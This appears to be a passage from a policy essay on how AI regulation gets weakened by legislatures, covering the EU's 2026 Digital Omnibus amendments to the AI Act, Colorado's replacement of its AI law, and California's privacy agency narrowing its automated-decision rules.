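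Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The government could choose not to use these powers, and Congress would then have few ways to respond. A bill could address this by requiring the department to answer an assessor's warning in writing within a fixed time and send the answer to a committee.

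These bills had poor prospects in the autumn. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in September, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders to hold a vote on their own bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

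## What happens when the legislature itself wants weaker rules?

When the legislature itself wants weaker rules, the tools described so far stop protecting the original duties, and some make those duties easier to weaken. A right to object, a report or a strict default helps only if enough legislators still want what the statute required. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed and narrowed parts of the AI Act, and Colorado replaced its AI law before it had applied to anyone.

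In the earlier bargaining example, the outcome depends heavily on what legislators want. The statute sets a strictness of 60, which applies directly if either chamber blocks a Commission measure. As long as Parliament wants 70, the Commission can't go below 60. If an election produces a Parliament that wants 40, while the Council still wants 50 and the Commission 30, Parliament will accept anything from 20 to 60 and the Council anything from 40 to 60. The Commission then chooses 40, which cuts the duty's strictness by a third even though the statute, the veto and the fallback haven't changed.

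### The making of the Digital Omnibus

The July 2026 amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, are better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. An omnibus is a law that changes several others at once. In the memorandum accompanying its proposal, the European Commission reported that standards and guidance were missing and that governments had been slow to appoint supervisory authorities. It said companies would therefore face higher costs if the high-risk duties began on time.

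The Commission wanted those duties to start only once standards or other support was ready. It also proposed to end companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and to stop requiring providers to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk duties. It estimated the savings at €297 million to €433 million and said protection would not fall.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study of alternatives that normally accompanies a major proposal. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no options worth comparing, although there were some, such as a shorter delay. The memorandum also does not estimate the harm that the duties might have prevented during the delay.

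| Date | Step | Votes for, against and abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission submits its proposal | |
| March 2026 | Governments agree their position in the Council | |
| 18 March | Parliament's two lead committees adopt a position | 101, 9, 8 |
| 26 March | The full Parliament adopts its position | 569, 45, 23 |
| 29 April | Talks between Parliament and the Council break down | |
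| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal | |
| 2 June | The committees approve the deal | 93, 4, 15 |
| 16 June | The full Parliament approves it | 423, 57, 174 |
| 29 June | The Council adopts the law | |
| 8 July | The presidents of both institutions sign it | |
| 27 July | The law enters into force | |

The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the date of the Commission's proposal, and the Council's *Voting result* (2026) gives the adoption date.

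Both chambers replaced the conditional start with fixed dates. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reports that governments also wanted to keep the registration duty. MEPs went further than the Commission on products. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, they wanted lighter AI duties for products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

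The April talks failed over this demand. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* describes Parliament's plan to take whole groups of products out of the directly applicable high-risk duties. The Council and the Commission opposed it, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Parliament started as the strictest of the three institutions in the bargaining example, but here it was the most lenient. The governments were also divided, and IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Germany pushed hard to limit what the Act requires of industry. The 7 May deal removed only machinery from the directly applicable rules.

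If the talks had failed for good, the duties for uses such as hiring would have begun on 2 August 2026 without standards. Neither chamber wanted that, so each could withhold its agreement to the postponement to get something else from the other. A strict default is supposed to make officials and companies finish their work in time, but here it gave MEPs who wanted exemptions something to bargain with.

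The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes in favour in the final vote in June. That was 65% of those taking part, down from 89% in March, mostly because more MEPs abstained. Some of the abstentions may have come from two right-wing groups that had tabled fourteen further amendments without success. The votes in favour were still well above the 361 that MEPs need to block a delegated act, so requiring an absolute majority would not have kept the original dates.

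The procedure took 250 days, whereas the original Act took more than three years. The amendments entered into force six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

### Delayed, narrowed, kept and added

The table sorts the main changes, using the text that the Future of Life Institute reprints.

| Change | Subject | 2024 Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | High-risk uses such as hiring and exams | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
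| Delayed | High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Delayed | Marking of AI-generated content, for generators already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Narrowed | High-risk AI in machinery | The Act's own duties, from 2 August 2027 | Separate safeguards in machinery law, due by 2 August 2028 |
| Narrowed | AI literacy of staff | Companies do their best to ensure a sufficient level | Since 27 July 2026, companies take measures to support it and need not guarantee any level |
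| Narrowed | Safety components of products | No definition of "safety function" | A part has one only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks |
| Narrowed | Registration of systems that providers judge exempt | Full entry in a public database | Shorter entry |
| Kept | The list of high-risk uses, and the duties on general-purpose models | | No change of substance |
| Added | Ban on AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | | From 2 December 2026 |
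| Added | Inspections of AI systems by the AI Office | National authorities supervise most systems | The AI Office alone supervises certain systems |

The new definition of a safety function matters because AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that fewer systems may count as high-risk. According to the law's recitals, the provider determines what its system is for, so a lift maker can treat software that predicts where passengers are waiting as a convenience. The maker can't rely on that description if a fault in the software could make the lift move with its doors open, because of the exception for dangerous failures mentioned earlier.

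Parliament and the Council added this definition themselves. The Commission had assured them that its proposal would not affect which systems were regulated, and the proposal also left machinery alone. Once a law is reopened for amendment, either chamber can ask for changes to parts that nobody had proposed to change.

The ban on "nudification" prohibits anyone from selling an app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs. The maker of a general image generator breaks the law only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without much technical work and the maker has not built in reasonable safeguards. Users break the law only if they set out to make such images.

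The AI Office gained the most from the amendments. It now supervises most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. In these cases it can enter business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Commission estimated that its proposal would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.

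### From late standards to late duties

In recital 40 of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators attribute the postponement to late standards, common specifications, other guidance and national authorities, and say that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. The standards bodies had indeed missed both of their 2025 deadlines. But the Commission and the governments in the Council were partly responsible for these delays. The Commission, which proposed the postponement, had the power to write common specifications itself when standards were late, and the governments, which adopted it, had to appoint the national authorities.

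If a duty depends on a body's preparatory work, that body can postpone the duty by falling behind, even unintentionally, if the legislature agrees to the delay. Companies that prepared on time are then worse off than those that waited. When the April talks collapsed, the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak complained to Reuters that European companies that had done "their homework" faced chaos.

The same thing could happen before December 2027. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have the supporting texts ready in time, but the law sets no penalty if it does not. A second amendment that took as long as the first would have to start by late March 2027. But legislators can move much faster, as they did in 2025 when they postponed companies' sustainability reporting within two months of the Commission's proposal.

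### Repair or deregulation?

Supporters of delay can point out that it sacrifices little protection when companies have no method for complying with a duty and no inspector to check them. Such a duty mostly costs careful companies money, because careless ones ignore it. The legislators also rejected some of the Commission's cuts. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* describes an obligation that the Commission wanted to remove and negotiators restored. When the high-risk duties for hiring software begin, they will be much the same as those passed in 2024.

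A large coalition of privacy and civil rights groups sees a rollback of protections under the name of simplification, according to The Next Web (2026). Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that businesses welcomed the later deadlines and wanted more relief for industrial AI, while consumer advocates feared a lower level of protection. The omnibus was one of ten that the Commission had put forward since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The AI Act might therefore have come under pressure even if the standards had been ready.

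Recital 39 supports the critics. According to the recital, selling a single unit is enough to qualify for the exemption described earlier for systems already on the market when the duties begin. If a company sells one copy of its exam-scoring system in November 2027, it can sell ten thousand identical copies in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

To separate the two readings, it helps to ask whether a change would have been needed if the standards had been in place. The new dates would not have been, so they are mainly a repair, though a generous one. The narrower literacy duty and the new definition of a safety function have little to do with standards. Their defenders can argue that the old wording was burdensome or unclear, but that concerns how much the law should require. The machinery change is the hardest to judge, because machinery makers did face two overlapping laws,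 and workers may end up equally safe if the Commission writes good safeguards by August 2028.

### Colorado replaces a law that never applied

According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), people billed Colorado's 2024 law as the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It covered AI used for important decisions about things like jobs, housing and health care, and it required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

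Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and that in a special session they agreed only to postpone the law to June 2026. Lawmakers and officials from the offices of the governor and the attorney general then formed a working group.

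In May 2026 the legislature passed SB 26-189, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law repeals and replaces the old one and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted at the time that a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it further.

Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must still disclose their use of AI and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Under the old law, a large landlord who screens tenants with software would have had to assess every year whether the software treated some groups unfairly. The new law requires the landlord to disclose the software but not to make that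 check. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many important safety and testing requirements are gone.

No control over the attorney general could have prevented this, because the legislature itself weakened the law. Democrats controlled both chambers throughout, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* lists Robert Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the original, among the new bill's sponsors. Coalitional drift can therefore happen without an election, when the same legislators change their minds or decide they can no longer defend a law.

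Goodwin links Colorado's decision to wider worries about overregulation, which it also sees in the Trump administration's attempts to block state AI laws and in the EU's postponement. The EU reached its deal only a week before Polis signed the bill, too late to have shaped it much. But the Commission's proposal had been public for almost six months, and legislators who want a delay can cite one in another jurisdiction.

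### California's privacy agency gives way

California's case is different because legislators did not change the statute. Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 by approving Proposition 24, and the legislature may amend that law only in ways that further its purpose. The agency's first drafts of its rules on automated decisions were broad, covering software that substantially helped a person decide and restricting the use of personal data for targeted advertising and AI training.

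In April 2025 the agency's board removed the restrictions on advertising and training and narrowed key definitions, as opposition from business lobbyists and state lawmakers grew. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) quotes board member Alastair Mactaggart, who warned that without the cuts "we will be sued repeatedly". Later that month, nearly 30 unions and digital rights and privacy groups urged the agency to keep going with the rules. About a week later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in support of the cuts, according to Route Fifty's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025).

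Mondaq's *California Regulator Releases Updated Draft Regulations, Scales Back Proposed AI Privacy Rules* (2025) reports that the next draft covered only technology that would "replace or substantially replace" human decisions. Suppose software ranks 400 job applicants and a recruiter studies the top twenty before choosing one. The earlier draft could have covered the software because its ranking substantially helped the recruiter. Under the narrower wording, the employer can argue that a person made the decision. Colorado's new law may reach further because it covers tools that "materially influence" a decision.

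The board approved the rules 5–0 on 24 July 2025 (IAPP, *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*). Businesses must follow the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025).

Newsom argued that the agency had gone beyond its mandate. If he was right, the pressure corrected bureaucratic drift towards stricter rules than the voters had approved. Even Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, had similar doubts, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*.

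Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* replies that Proposition 24 expressly told the agency to write rules on people's rights when businesses use automated decision-making. This is a strong argument that the agency could have kept its definition of automated decisions broad, but a weaker one for regulating AI training, which is a different activity from deciding about a person. So some of the cuts may have brought the rules closer to the statute, while the narrower definition probably left people with less protection than the statute allowed.

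### Controlling the agency or protecting it

California had only partly protected its agency from the legislature. Legislators could not easily rewrite the statute, but they share the power to choose and remove the agency's five board members with the governor and the attorney general. Board members who receive critical letters from the people who appointed them can tell what those people want without a formal order. The agency also knew that companies could sue.

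Full protection would have its own cost, since nobody could then correct an agency that misread the law in either direction. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a statute sets a strictness of 60. A controlled agency does whatever the current majority wants, which is 60 if the majority still supports the law and something lower by d points if it does not. Let q be the probability of a hostile majority and b the number of points by which an independent agency would depart from the statute. Independence then keeps the rule closer to the statute, on average, when

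b < q × d

If a hostile majority would cut the rule by 30 points and an independent agency would miss by 10, independence is better once the chance of a hostile majority exceeds one in three. If the agency would miss by 25, that chance must exceed five in six. Legislators can rarely estimate well how far the agency would miss or how likely a hostile majority is. But the longer a law has to last, the more likely it is to face one.

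Independence also does not protect a law from amendment. The clauses that forbid the Commission to lower the AI Act's level of protection do not bind Parliament and the Council, so the legislators could take machinery out of the high-risk rules without meeting that condition. The Act has some protection because only the Commission can propose legislation, so MEPs who want to relax the Act must wait for the Commission to propose a change. This helps only while the Commission wants to keep the law as it is, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it.

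Some would say that legislators should be free to weaken the rules. The Parliament elected in 2024 has as much right to decide on AI as the one before it, and it amended the Act in a recorded vote that citizens can judge. Legislators' letters to an agency are harder to defend, because they can change what a law does in practice without a vote. Such letters are more effective when the legislature has made the agency easier to control.

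An early start date may protect a duty from later majorities without giving an agency more independence. The AI Act's original bans and its duties on general-purpose models already applied in November 2025, and the omnibus did not change their substance. The high-risk duties had not begun, and neither had Colorado's. Before a duty starts, companies can see what it will cost them, but nobody has yet benefited from it, so nobody would notice losing it. The evidence is thin, because the EU's high-risk duties also depended on standards that were missing, and the literacy duty was narrowed even though it had applied since February 2025.
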